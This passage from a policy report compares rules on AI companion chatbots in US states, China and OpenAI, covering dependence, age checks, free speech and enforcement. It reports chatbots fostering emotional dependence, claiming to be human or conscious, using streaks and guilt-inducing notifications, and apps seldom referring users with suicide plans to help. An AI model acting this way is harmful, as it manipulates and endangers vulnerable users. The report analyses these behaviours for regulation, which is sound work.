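| Limits on encouraging dependence | Most of the 12 states, China, OpenAI | China, OpenAI | None |
| Ban on claiming to be human | Several states | Washington | None |
| Ban on implying feelings or consciousness | Some states, OpenAI | None | None |
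| Ban on romantic role-play | Some states, China, OpenAI | None | None |
| Age checks | Colorado | Colorado | Georgia, Australia |

Only the last row ties a duty to explicit content, and that duty is an age check. Georgia requires companies to estimate users' ages where this is proportionate to the risk that minors will reach features that can produce explicit material. In Australia, SpaceXSI may withhold adult content until it establishes that the user is 18 or over. Neither rule protects adults against dependence, delusion or crisis once they pass the check.

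The other rules divide users by age, and products by whether they imitate a continuing human relationship. Dividing by product gives people with chatbot partners some protections that users of a customer-service bot lack. It also fits the experimental evidence better than a rule about erotica would, since relationship-seeking increases attachment even without sexual content. But people also fall in love with general assistants. Most of the conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs of harmed users were with ChatGPT, which a law about companion products may not cover.

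### Are the definitions too vague?

Companies have to guess which products China's phrase "sustained emotional interaction" covers, and the mass closure of personas shows that they may shut personas down when unsure. American companies have a similar complaint. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the California Broadband & Video Association opposed a bill because it considered the definition of a companion chatbot, taken from existing state law, too broad, and it asked for New York's definition instead.

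Dependence is even harder to define, because the same habit can comfort one person and be compulsive for another. Legislators can avoid part of the problem by regulating what a chatbot does instead of what the user feels. Moore and colleagues' judges recognised claims of sentience much more reliably than platonic affection, so a ban on sincere claims of consciousness is more enforceable than a ban on excessive warmth. Rules on streaks, notifications and replies to a goodbye would be easier to check than either ban.

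Regulators can also explain how they will judge a company. Colorado's law requires "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors. In August the state's attorney general proposed rules under which the office would consider how effective the available safeguards are, and whether the company tested its product, monitored it, fixed problems and kept records. A company can follow criteria like these without knowing exactly when comfort becomes dependence.

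### Free speech and adult choice

In the United States, a law that stopped a chatbot from telling an adult "I love you" would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because it would restrict words the adult wanted to read. Google has already raised free-speech questions in the Gavalas case. Courts have not settled how far First Amendment protection extends to chatbots. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat its output as protected speech.

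Restrictions on chatbots are legally safer if they apply only to users under 18. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify ages, even though the checks also burden adults. This may help explain why states protect minors first, but they may still be able to protect adults in some ways. For example, they could ban chatbots from claiming to be human, since that claim is false. They could also ban streaks, or notifications sent to ask why the user has left, since these bans concern how the product works more than which ideas it may express.

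The objection from paternalism is strongest against China's rule on emergency contacts. Even a good detector raises many false alarms, so a company that called a relative each time would reveal many users' harmless romances and dark stories to their families. China could keep the duty to intervene but let adults choose the contact in advance. A rule that only requires a chatbot to let users leave when they say goodbye is much harder to call paternalistic.

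### Can anyone enforce the rules?

OpenAI can change its own rules at any time. *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026) reports that when the product launched, Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that nobody could hold the company to its word if it policed itself. Still, written rules give outsiders a standard to test the company against. For example, OpenAI's own scores for emotional reliance would mean little if the company had never stated its rules.

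American enforcement mostly comes after harm has occurred, through lawsuits, penalties and action by state attorneys general. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

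A company might also have a crisis protocol that doesn't work. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, when users had a suicide plan, companion apps seldom referred them to help. These results don't prove that any company broke the law in New York or California, because most of the team works in Singapore and companies may use different safeguards in different places. But a regulator could repeat the test from an American account in an afternoon, and would learn more than by reading the protocol on the company's website.

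China checks products before launch, but its enforcement also has gaps. Its national identity system should make minors easy to identify, but they can register with an adult's ID number. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the measures took effect, says only that the app "may" require age verification, and minors who don't disclose their age may never enter its restricted mode. Adults who depend on a companion have no comparable mode, so they are protected only if the company detects the dependence and decides to act.
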